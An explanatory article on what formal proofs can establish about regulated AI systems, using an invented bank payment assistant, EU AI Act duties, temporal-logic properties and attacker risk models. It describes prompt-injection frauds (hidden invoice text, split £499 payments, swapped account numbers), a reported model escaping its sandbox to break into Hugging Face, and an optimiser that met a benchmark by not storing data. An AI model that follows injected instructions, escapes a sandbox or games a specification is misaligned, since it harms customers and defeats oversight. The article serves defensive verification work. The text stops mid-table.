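# Formal risk models and verification for regulated AI systems: what a proof can and cannot establish

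## What a formal proof about an AI system says

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have long applied it to controllers in aircraft and medical devices. For about ten years, researchers have been trying to extend it to systems that contain AI. Such a proof gives certainty only about the model. How much it establishes about the running system, and about the harm a regulator wants to prevent, depends on what the model's builders included and left out.

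In an invented example, a bank offers its customers an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The assistant reads a customer's e-mail, which can come from anyone, picks out the invoices and prepares the payments. An e-mail filter, which is a trained classifier, is meant to stop hostile messages before the assistant reads them. A payment rule in ordinary program code checks each payment the assistant prepares, for instance against a limit for new payees. A human approver must confirm the payment before any money moves.

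The filter is there because of prompt injection, which *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines as an attempt to redirect a system through an instruction that an attacker has written into untrusted content. An assistant whose job is to read strangers' e-mail cannot avoid such content. An invoice, for example, might include white text on a white page that tells the assistant to pay it first and to send the money to a particular account. This can work because current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) traces this weakness to the models' architecture and does not expect a better system prompt to remove it.

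### System, environment, property

A verification claim has the form "system S, in environment E, satisfies property P", written E, S ⊨ P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) presents verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) uses the same form and warns that anyone starting a proof has to assume that E and P are correct.

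For the bank, S could be the payment gate, the code that applies the payment rule, waits for the approver and releases the money. P could be "no payment leaves the bank unless the approver has confirmed it". E contains all the proof's assumptions, which are that an attacker can send any e-mail but cannot log in as the approver, and that money leaves the bank only through the gate.

E can also include the language model, represented as a component that may request any payment at any time. This is an over-approximation, because the component can do more than the real model would, and it makes the proof independent of how the model behaves. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to fail for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where so loose a description of the surroundings would produce too many spurious bug reports for verification to be useful. The payment gate is easier to verify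 this way because it can always refuse a request.

Now suppose E is different because the bank still runs an overnight batch job that sends payments from a file, and the assistant can write to that file. The theorem about the gate is still true, but it doesn't cover payments sent through the batch job.

Another option is to change P. As worded above, P does not require the payment the system sends to match the one the approver saw. If the approver confirms a plumber's bill and an injected instruction then swaps the account number, P still holds. A better P would require the approver to confirm the payee and amount of the payment the system sends.

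In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves results that depend on this difference. He studies agents (LLM systems that act through software tools) that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. A runtime monitor, software that watches the running system and can block its actions, checks every tool call. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent counts as "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn through an injection only what the reference agent would also reveal on some input.

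In one design, the user approves the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can use that approval to send private data, so the design fails. In another, the user approves the exact wording of the reply. An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages gains nothing, so this design passes. With no change to the software, the same design fails if the attacker can also see when messages arrive. The monitor lets the injected message through only when the private data equal the approved reply, and the reply then arrives one step early, so the attacker learns whether the two are equal.

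Dongol's property also covers only leaks of information. He leaves hijacking out of scope, where an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything, and a fraudulent payment is mostly that. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) takes up integrity and robustness for the same kind of agent. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, distinguish four properties that "secure" might mean:

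- the agent pursues only authorised objectives;
- each single action serves those objectives;
- commands come from authenticated sources;
- information flows respect privilege boundaries.

A vendor who has proved the last of these for the bank's assistant has shown that a customer's data stay where they belong, but the money could still go to the wrong account. A system can also satisfy a security property easily by doing nothing. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure under his definition, and a bank that never pays anyone likewise satisfies P. Someone has to check separately that the system still does its job.

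### Three ways of proving

Model checking is the most automatic method. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes the property in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "never sent before confirmed". An algorithm then determines whether the property holds. If it does not, the engineer gets a counterexample that shows the source of the problem. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) stress this feature in *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture. For the payment gate, the counterexample might be the plumber's bill being confirmed, altered and then sent. The number of states can make model checking difficult. The system, or an abstraction of it, must have finitely many states, and each new component can multiply them. In a separate talk, also titled *Model Checking*, Clarke described his own work as a 27-year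 quest to overcome this "state explosion problem".

Theorem proving with a proof assistant takes more human labour, but one theorem can cover infinitely many systems. A person writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, and the proof assistant accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and his theory, with its 25 example agents, runs to about 31,600 lines. His "fence theorem" holds for every plan. If the monitor withdraws all the tools that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives them back, the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only messages. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The bank could hardly use it, because its assistant is meant to prepare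 payments from e-mails, and a fence that covers the payment tool would remove that tool as soon as the assistant opened an e-mail.

Verifiers can compute sound bounds when an exact answer would take too much computation and a safe estimate is enough. A verifier is sound if whatever it declares proved is true of the model it was given. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives a small example. An agent wants to send a text that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that each contains confidential material as 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. Given these estimates, however, the probability that at least one contains confidential material can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on how the two are correlated.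 A monitor that uses 0.70 avoids underestimating that probability, whatever the correlation.

For long chains of actions, computing the exact worst case takes too long while the agent waits, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute a proven upper bound instead. If the bound is under the threshold, the true risk is too. Because the bound can be higher than the true risk, the monitor sometimes blocks a harmless action. Neural network verifiers often work similarly, computing a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every input in some region.

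### Every case in the model, or the cases tried

A proof covers every case in the model at once, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. Wing considers this the main attraction of proof, because nobody can check a very large or infinite set of inputs one by one. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he knew of an exception, since testing every input of a function with finitely many inputs amounts to a proof.

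Nobody can list every possible hostile e-mail, and attackers adapt. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. A good score on last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that the bank's filter will stop next year's.

Unlike a proof, a test can run on the real assistant, with the real mail server and a real approver at the end of a long day, so it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to model. The proof's "every case" means every case in the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that relies on formal methods, states that its guarantees hold in the ideal model and that what they mean for reality depends on how well the model describes it. The bank would therefore want test results as well as a proof.

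### Hazards, threats and risk

Regulators mostly speak of risk, so some of their terms need defining. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm without anyone intending it, such as a smudged decimal point on a genuine invoice. A threat comes from a person who intends harm, here a fraudster who sends invoices with hidden instructions. The bank's threat model is its statement of what it wants to protect, who may attack it and what the attacker can do. In a security proof, most of the threat model goes into E, and what the bank wants to protect goes into P.

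A risk model starts from the threats or hazards and adds the paths by which they lead to harm, the probability of each step, and the size of the resulting loss. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, and a supervisor has to decide whether it is acceptable. A plain yes from a verifier rules out some of the paths, provided that E is true, but does not quantify the residual risk.

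### Three things a proof may be about

A supplier could truthfully call the bank's assistant "formally verified" after proving something about the trained network, the software around it, or the risk model, although these proofs would establish very different things.

For a network such as the e-mail filter, a provable property might be that its verdict stays the same when the sender changes a few characters. Wing replaces the environment with the data, D, and writes D, M ⊨ P, where M is the learned model and P is the property. D has to include data that the model has not yet seen. Proving P for all possible data would be pointless, since the model is only meant to work on the kind that occurs in the world. Somebody therefore has to describe that kind in advance, and Wing asks how anyone can trust the description. P is also hard to specify, because nobody has a formal definition of "hostile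 e-mail". Seshia and colleagues met the same difficulty with software that recognises pedestrians, and they advised stating the property for the whole system rather than for the component. An example of a whole-system property is "No unconfirmed payment leaves the bank".

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties that verification could secure in the software around the network: that an agent acts only within approved systems, that access controls govern what a process reads and writes, and that limits on taking data out hold. Dongol's theorems also concern this software. He lets the attacker choose how the language model misbehaves, within stated limits, and proves that the monitor handles that misbehavior. If the bank's proof allows the LLM to request anything, the bank can install a new LLM without redoing the proof, which is useful while models change every few months.

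A proof about the risk model establishes a property of a calculation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that their figure is never lower than the worst case consistent with the failure rates they start from. They also assume that the attacker cannot influence those rates, and they leave checking that assumption out of scope. The assumption is doubtful for the bank, because a fraudster writes e-mails specifically to get past the filter.

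### Three gaps between the proof and the bank

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, and a correspondence between the formal object and the deployed system. Any of these can be wrong even if the proof is valid.

The implementation gap is the difference between the verified object and the system that runs. For example, the bank verifies its design for the payment gate, and then a programmer makes the gate resend timed-out payments without asking the approver again.

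The model gap is the difference between the modelled world and the real one. For example, the bank's E assumes that a confirmation always comes from the approver, which is false if a fraudster has the approver's password. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must meet for his theorems to apply. A deployment does not meet them if, for instance, the agent also has a browser that the monitor does not control. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) classes this incident partly as a model gap, because the evaluators had assumed that the sandbox was isolated. A proof that included this assumption in its E would have remained valid throughout the break-in.

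The specification gap is the difference between the property proved and what the law required or the public wanted. Krentsel and colleagues call it the requirement gap. In their example, an AI optimiser was asked to speed up a database and reached about six times the throughput by not storing the data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what its users put into it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes between whether a checker is sound with respect to a formal statement and whether that statement is faithful to the requirement. Even a perfectly sound checker can verify a statement that leaves out part of the requirement.

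Krentsel and colleagues also describe a failure that a sound proof does prevent, in which a test suite accepts a program that violates the written requirements in some case the model allows. A proof cannot address the specification and model gaps, and they think nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. They allow exceptions for small, bounded problems. If people only want an 8-bit adder to give the correct sum, modulo 256, for every pair of inputs, then the property is exactly what they want and the model contains every case. Both gaps can reopen if people also care about the adder's timing or its behaviour in the heat.

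The bank's case is very different from the adder's. The bank's P requires the approver to confirm each payment, so an approver who clicks "confirm" all day without reading still satisfies P.

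## Turning a legal duty into a property that can be checked

The bank's engineers chose the property for the payment gate, but a regulator starts from a legal text. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is one of the most comprehensive on AI. It puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank would be the provider of its assistant.

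### What the AI Act requires, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). According to the recitals, the technical standards for showing compliance are late. A system already on the market at the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launched its assistant in early 2027 and replaced the language model every few months would have to determine whether a new model is such a change.

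A lawyer would also have to settle whether the assistant is high-risk before anybody wrote a formula. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists high-risk financial systems that score people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. None of them prepares payments, so the assistant may well not be high-risk. The example assumes that it is, because the purpose here is to examine the wording of the duties.

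*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of the harm. Under *Article 9*, the provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. Deciding which harms these categories cover requires interpretation. The theft of £450, for example, harms nobody's health, so a lawyer who wanted to bring it under Article 9 would probably argue from the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

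The provider's estimate must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The approver who confirms payments without reading them is a plausible case. Article 15 covers the fraudster, who isn't a user of the system, because it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Prompt injection fits that description well. According to Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the AI system extra training, so a rule in the payment code is a legitimate kind of measure.

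Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after these measures, both from each hazard and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". This requirement does not specify who judges or what level of risk is acceptable. The duty falls on the provider, so the bank judges first, and a supervisor may disagree later. The same article also requires numerical limits, which the provider chooses. The provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose in advance, then test the system against them.

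Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Commission need only encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose, which helps a little. A filter in front of a payment system presumably needs a higher level than one that sorts newsletters.

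The language model inside the assistant comes under different rules. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risk that comes from their advanced capabilities and can spread at scale to everyone who builds on them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, describes how developers of such models can meet their duties. A developer who signs it commits to writing scenarios of how each systemic risk could lead to harm, modelling the risk from those scenarios with state-of-the-art methods, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a grade such as "moderate", and the developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. These risk models deal with harms on the scale of help with biological weapons, so the bank could not use one to estimate the chance of an invoice fraud.

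### Which duties become properties

A proof could cover much more of some duties than of others. The third column of the table lists what somebody still has to decide or check by other means.

| Duty | What the bank could prove about a model | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Every payment sent has a log entry | Which other events matter |
| Stop on command, in a safe state (Article 14) | After a stop command, the gate sends nothing | Whether stopping halfway through a batch is safe |
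| Two people verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it (Article 14) | Two different user accounts confirmed before the action | Whether both people were competent, and whether they looked |
| Residual risk is acceptable (Article 9) | The modelled probability of a given loss is at most *p* | The value of *p* |
| Appropriate robustness (Article 15) | The filter's verdict survives every change of a stated kind | Which changes, and how many failures are tolerable |
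| Overseers can remain aware that they may over-rely on the system (Article 14) | Very little | Nearly everything |

Logging, limits and approval before action are easy to formalise because they concern events that software can observe, in an order it can enforce. They still leave some details open. *Article 12* gives a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Other providers must record events "relevant for" spotting risks and monitoring the system. The AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data this means. Once the bank has written its list of events, proving that the gate logs them is routine, but nobody can prove that the list is the right one.

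The duties that use the words "acceptable" and "appropriate" state a property but omit the number needed to check it. Fraunhofer FOKUS, in its guide *Article 15*, divides the evidence for that article into yes-or-no items and items that need assessment in context. Three of the four yes-or-no items are documents or test evidence: a record of accuracy and its limits, robustness test reports, and security test results. The fourth is a working alert system. The items that need assessment include whether the accuracy threshold suits the use and whether the tests were thorough. A bank's filter could therefore meet every yes-or-no item while missing half of all hostile e-mails, provided the bank had documented that miss rate.

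Software properties cannot express duties about people. The biometric rule in Article 14 requires two people to verify a match, and both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Software can be checked for whether it requires confirmations from two accounts. For competence, an engineer could add a training field to the staff database and prove that only people marked "trained" can confirm a match, but that would only prove something about the database. To find out whether the training worked, a supervisor has to talk to the staff or watch them work.

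### How many interpretations lie in between

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) listed 66 activities by which an assessor could check the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They grouped the duties under eleven headings. Seven came from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, and they added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then split these into 48 smaller requirements, some stated in the Act and some that they considered reasonable to derive from it. For each requirement, they looked for a checking method in standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law or the research literature.

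They class 53 of the activities as controls, such as keeping a responsibility chart, and 13 as tests, such as deliberately attacking the system. None is a formal proof, and their scheme has no natural place for one, since it defines testing as empirical evaluation and controls as process-based safeguards. They do cite an international standard on formal methods for neural network robustness, as a reference for risk analysis and performance evidence.

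Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as one workable reading of the law among several, and their case study supports that caution. It concerns an intrusion detector for vehicles, which they are analysing with the truck maker Scania. Article 14 requires that people can override a system's output while it is in use. The mapping turns this into the activity "manual override", where an assessor confirms that a human can take control at any time during operation. The Scania entry instead states that engineers and operators can override the detector's decisions and relabel data during development. That may be fair for a system still in development, but proving that statement would not show that people can override the detector in a truck on the road, as the law requires.

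By this count, the text passes through four interpretations before it describes a particular system: the grouping, the splitting, the choice of a method and the application to the case. A proof adds at least two more, because someone has to write the statement as a formula and decide what in the model counts as "override" or "confirmed". Even if each interpretation is reasonable, the result can differ from what the law requires, so anyone who submits a proof should record each one separately.

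### Reading three properties

Temporal logic describes runs of a system, where a run is a sequence of states. Two symbols are enough for most of the bank's rules. G *p* ("globally *p*") means that *p* is true in every state of the run, and F *p* ("finally *p*") means that *p* is true now or in some later state. The arrow → means "if ... then". The bank's main property is then

**G (sent → confirmed)**

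In every state, if the gate is sending a payment, the approver has already confirmed that payment. This formula, like the next one, must hold for each payment separately.

The logging duty could become

**G (sent → F logged)**

The formula G (sent → F logged) means that whenever the gate sends a payment, a log entry for it eventually follows. It sets no deadline, so an entry that appears ten years later satisfies it, and an inspector who finds no entry today cannot show a breach because one might still appear. The bank can set a deadline by replacing F with F≤60, which means "within 60 seconds", or it can use G (sent → logged) to require that the entry exist before the money leaves.

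The third kind of property has a probability in it:

**P≤0.001 [ F≤365 (stolen > 10,000) ]**

Here *stolen* is the total in pounds that fraudsters have taken through the assistant since the start of the year. Under the formula, the probability that this total passes £10,000 within 365 days must be at most one in a thousand. The £10,000 limit and the probability are both invented, as any bank's would be to some degree. The formula includes the size of the loss because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and "the probability of a fraud is at most 0.001" would not distinguish a theft of £5 from one of £5 million. A bank could state several such properties, with a lower probability for each larger loss. The next section covers how to compute these probabilities and how to account for attackers who choose their moves.

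The property also has to specify whose losses *stolen* covers. If it covers all customers together, the one-in-a-thousand chance applies to the whole bank. If it covers a single customer, a bank with 100,000 customers could satisfy the formula and still expect around 100 of them each year to lose more than £10,000.

### Forty payments of £499

Suppose the bank worries about the approver who confirms everything unread. It decides to ask for approval only when it matters, and the new rule is "no payment over £500 without approval":

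**G (sent ∧ amount > 500 → confirmed)**

The symbol ∧ means "and". The gate's code waits for the approver if a payment is over £500. A model checker correctly confirms the property within seconds. Then an e-mail arrives with hidden instructions for the assistant to pay forty invoices of £499 each. No single payment is over £500, so the gate sends all forty and the customer loses £19,960. The property doesn't cover the total, which is what the customer cares about.

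The obvious repair is a cumulative limit. Let *T* be the total of all payments that have left the customer's account without approval in the past 30 days, including the one the gate is about to send. The new property is

**G (T ≤ 500)**

Now the first £499 goes out and the second waits for the approver. The phrase "a £500 limit" leaves out several details of *T* that matter. If *T* were kept separately for each payee, the fraudster would use forty payees. If it reset at midnight, he could take nearly £500 at 23:59 and the same again at 00:01. With a rolling 24-hour window the limit would hold, but he could still take £500 a day, or £182,500 a year. The 30-day window cuts this to about £6,500 a year, but it sends more of the customer's ordinary bills to the approver.

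Timing also matters. If the gate reads *T*, decides, and only then adds the new payment, two payments that arrive together may both be checked against a *T* of zero and both go out. A model checker will find this fault if the model treats reading and adding as separate steps. A modeller who merged them into one step for simplicity would get a valid proof, but the fault would remain in the implementation gap.

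Even a perfect cumulative limit does not detect altered payee details. If the plumber's bill from the earlier example is for £450, swapping the account number leaves it under the limit. So the bank might add a third rule requiring approval for the first payment to any account number. The table shows what happens to four frauds as the bank adds the rules.

| Fraud | Approval over £500 | Cumulative limit instead | Limit, plus approval for new account numbers |
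|---|---|---|---|
| 40 payments of £499 to a new account | £19,960 leaves | £499 leaves, the rest wait | All wait |
| £450 plumber's bill with the account number changed | £450 leaves | £450 leaves | Waits |
| £499 from each of 1,000 customers, to a new account | £499,000 leaves | £499,000 leaves | All wait |
| £1,800 invoice from an invented supplier, which the approver confirms | £1,800 leaves | £1,800 leaves | £1,800 leaves |

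The table assumes that the customers have made no other unapproved payments that month. "Waits" means only that a person has to decide. If the approver's screen shows the plumber's name and the amount but no account number, the plumber's bill is paid as well. The bank can add the account number to the screen and require the approver to confirm it. Changing the approval rule wouldn't fix the last row, because the gate can't check whether a supplier exists. That would require a trusted register of suppliers, and the register's accuracy would become another environment assumption.

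### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A formula "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So G (sent ∧ amount > 500 → confirmed) holds in any model where no payment over £500 ever occurs, regardless of how the gate handles approval. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and a verifier reports it as an ordinary success.

A property that requires approval for payments over £500 can easily pass just because no amount in the model exceeds the property's limit. An engineer might restrict amounts in the model to the range 0 to 500 to reduce the number of states. Or the property might set the limit at 50,000, in pence, while the model holds amounts in pounds and stops at 10,000. In either case, the property would pass even if the approval code were missing. If two assumptions about the environment contradict each other, no run satisfies both, and the verifier can then prove every property,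 including that all payments are fraudulent.

*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, reports that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design at IBM. According to the paper, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. The engineers were experienced and the chips were well understood, so it would be surprising if first drafts of formulas about AI systems did much better.

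An engineer can check whether a property is empty by asking the model checker to prove that its trigger never occurs, here G ¬(sent ∧ amount > 500), where ¬ means "not". This proof ought to fail and produce a counterexample, a run in which the gate sends a payment over £500. The engineer can then read the run to see whether the approver confirmed the payment as the bank intended. If the proof succeeds, the original property was empty, because the gate never sends such a payment in the model. Anyone who receives a proof as evidence can ask for one such run per property, and can read it without much knowledge of logic.

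### Testing the property itself

A property can be wrong without being vacuous, as in the case of the forty payments. A bank can look for these other errors with methods much like those for testing software.

Before writing the formula, a team can list some runs that the law or common sense would allow, and then some that it would forbid. The forty payments and the changed account number belong on the second list. The engineer then checks whether the formula accepts every allowed run and rejects every forbidden one. People who have never seen temporal logic can write these lists, and a fraud investigator will probably write a better one than the engineer.

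Counterexamples from the model checker supply more cases. When a proof fails, the fault is sometimes in the property, which forbids something the system was right to do. For instance, a bank might send a refund it owes a customer without an approver's confirmation, which violates G (sent → confirmed). The engineer then has to write an exception, which needs careful review because an attacker may be able to make a payment look like a refund.

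Another method is to put deliberate faults into the model. The engineer deletes the comparison with 500, lets the running total reset after each payment, or makes the gate take the account number from the latest e-mail, and reruns the proof for each fault. If the set of properties is good, the proof fails every time. If the cumulative limit is the only property, the proof fails for the first two faults but still succeeds for the third. The engineer can then see that a rule about account numbers is missing, without waiting for a real fraud. The method only tests faults that someone has thought of, although tools can generate many simple ones.

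Independent review catches a different kind of mistake. In one useful form, a reviewer who can read the formula receives it without the law and writes in plain English what it permits. A lawyer then compares that text with the article. The reviewer also works without the engineer's explanation, because reviewers who have it tend to read it into the formula. The review should cover the definitions too, because most of what went wrong with *T* was in its definition, not in the short formula around it.

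### Properties drafted by language models

Few lawyers write temporal logic, so they might ask a language model to translate a legal article into a formula. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues tested an early version of this in *nl2spec* (2023). They used 36 difficult sentences that experts had translated into temporal logic. The best model they tried, OpenAI's Codex, got fewer than half right at the first attempt. When a person could see how the model had translated each phrase and correct its mistakes, the share rose to more than four in five. Current models are many generations newer and would surely do better on those sentences. Human correction will probably still help, though, because some of the sentences were ambiguous, and even a better model cannot determine which meaning the writer intended.

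Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), had models write postconditions, which are statements of what must be true when a piece of program code finishes. They measured whether correct code satisfies each postcondition and how many faulty versions of the code it rejects. The second measure uses the method of deliberate faults again, and it matters because a postcondition can be true but nearly useless. For example, "The total is never negative" is true of the bank's *T* but stops no fraud. The better postconditions caught 64 real bugs in a public collection of faults from Java programs.

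Neither study used legal text, which is vaguer than most descriptions of software. Tan's distinction between a sound checker and a faithful statement applies to these drafts. For "every payment needs the approver's confirmation", a model might write G (sent → F confirmed). This looks right, but it allows a payment to be sent before the approver has confirmed it. If the same model also writes the gate's code and its tests, the formula, code and tests may all share the misreading, and every check would then pass.

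An easy safeguard is to get two drafts from different sources, preferably with at least one written by a person. A program can decide whether two formulas of this kind mean the same thing, and if they don't, it produces a run that satisfies one and violates the other. For the draft above and G (sent → confirmed), that run might be one in which a payment is sent on Monday and the approver confirms it on Tuesday. A lawyer can say whether that is allowed, even without being able to read either formula.

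## Modelling the threats and computing the risk

One of the bank's formulas limits the probability that fraudsters take more than £10,000 in a year. To check it, the bank needs a risk model from which a program can compute that probability. The risk model needs a threat model precise enough for the program to read.

### Writing down the attacker

The bank formalises its threat model by turning each part into states, variables and actions. The asset is the customers' money, so the bank defines a bad state in which a payment has gone to a fraudster. The entry points are the variables the fraudster can write to, such as the text of an incoming e-mail. His powers are the actions he can take, each with a condition for when it is available. The boundary determines which variables the model includes. If the bank draws it around the filter, the assistant, the payment gate and the approver, the overnight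 batch file lies outside it.

A model checker never tries an action that is missing from the model, so the list of actions should be easy to review. *AgentRFC* (2026), which examines the protocols that AI agents use to communicate with tools and each other, models each of the attacker's powers as its own action, separate from the normal steps of the protocol and the environment. A reviewer who thinks an action is missing can add it and run the check again.

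### The Dolev-Yao attacker

The classic formal attacker comes from cryptography. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) defined him by what he can do and assumed very little about how he would behave. They studied ways of sending a secret with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it. Their attacker can obtain any message on the network. As a legitimate user, he can start a conversation with anyone, and anyone can start one with him. He cannot break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of keys. In *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, every message passes through this same adversary, who can read, alter or redirect it but can decrypt it only with the right key.

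In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, such an attacker learns a secret without breaking any encryption. Alice encrypts the secret for Bob and writes her name on the outside of the message. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for whoever is named as the sender and sending it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the secret for the attacker and sends it to him.

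Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text fixes this, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired protocol is secure against anything the attacker in their model might do. Adding another layer of encryption, which sounds like an improvement, makes the protocol insecure again. Few people would find the attack on this version by informal reasoning, because the attacker has to start two conversations of his own and insert parts of old messages into them.

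A protocol is secure in their sense if no sequence of the attacker's operations produces the secret. They call this definition conservative because some sequences work only if Alice starts another conversation, which she may never do. Their proofs do not cover other kinds of sabotage, which they note can also defeat a protocol.

For AI agents, *AgentRFC* gives this attacker three more powers. The attacker can put instructions into a tool's output that the language model then follows, forge the description of what a tool or agent may do, and pass on a delegated permission more widely than its owner intended.

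A yes-or-no answer about such an attacker is not much use to the bank, which needs probabilities to tell a good design from a bad one. Dolev and Yao could treat encryption as perfect, but the filter misses some hostile e-mails, the LLM sometimes follows hidden instructions, and the approver sometimes confirms a bad payment. All three can fail in the same run, so the answer is "insecure". It stays "insecure" even if an improvement makes fraud a thousand times rarer, as long as each safeguard can still fail.

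### Choosing a kind of risk model

Five kinds of model are common, and they differ mainly in how they handle dependence, time and choice.

| Model | What it contains | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tree | An attacker's goal, split by AND and OR into the steps towards it | Setting out the routes to one kind of attack |
| Fault tree | A hazard, split in the same way into accidental failures | Parts that fail without an attacker |
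| Bayesian network | Variables whose probabilities depend on other variables | Safeguards that share causes of failure |
| Markov chain | States, with steps that all happen by chance | Processes in which order or repetition matters but nobody chooses |
| Markov decision process | The same, plus states in which somebody chooses the next action | Attackers who pick their moves |

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates fault trees and attack trees with a drone that might crash into a person. In the fault tree, the drone crashes if it has a damaged rotor (probability 0.7) or goes out of control. It goes out of control if there is a miscalculation (0.2) or messages get lost (0.5). If the causes are independent, these illustrative numbers give a crash probability of 0.88. An attacker can also make messages get lost by flooding the network.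 This requires both identifying the receiving components and generating the traffic, so the attack tree joins the two steps with an AND. Attaching the attack tree to the fault tree under "messages get lost" produces an attack-fault tree, which covers both accidents and attacks.

The bank's tree would have "fraudulent payment" at the top, with the failures of the filter, the LLM and the approver joined by an AND beneath it. A fraud investigator can look at such a tree and point out a missing branch, which is probably the best reason to draw one. But Pekaric and colleagues note that attack-fault trees cannot model the state of the system. The bank's cumulative limit depends on state, because whether a £499 payment goes out depends on how much has already gone out that month. The bank needs a Markov chain or a Markov decision process to model that limit.

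*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the usual definition of a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, a set of actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, probabilities of the possible next states that add up to 1. Fixing the action in every state leaves only chance, so the process becomes a Markov chain. A Markov decision process therefore contains one Markov chain for each set of choices the attacker could make, and the task is to find the worst of these chains.

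### Computing the worst case

Suppose the bank's fraudster has two methods. He can hide instructions in white text on an invoice, or he can write an ordinary-looking message that appears to come from a known supplier and says its bank details have changed. The table gives invented failure rates for each safeguard. The next section explains how to find real ones.

| Method | Filter misses it | LLM follows it | Approver confirms it |
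|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Changed details | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The model needs seven states for one e-mail. The fraudster picks a method in the "new e-mail" state. Each of the two methods then has a "past the filter" state and a "waiting for the approver" state. The other two states are "paid", which is the bad one, and "stopped".

Let V(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching "paid" from state s, whatever the fraudster does. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states the equations for V in this form:

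- V(paid) = 1
- V(stopped) = 0
- V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), for every other state s

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the average of V over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the attacker's choices. In states where nobody chooses, there is only one action, so the maximum has no effect.

Value iteration is the usual way to solve the equations. The program sets V to 1 for "paid" and to 0 for every other state, then recomputes each state's value from the previous round's values.

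| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
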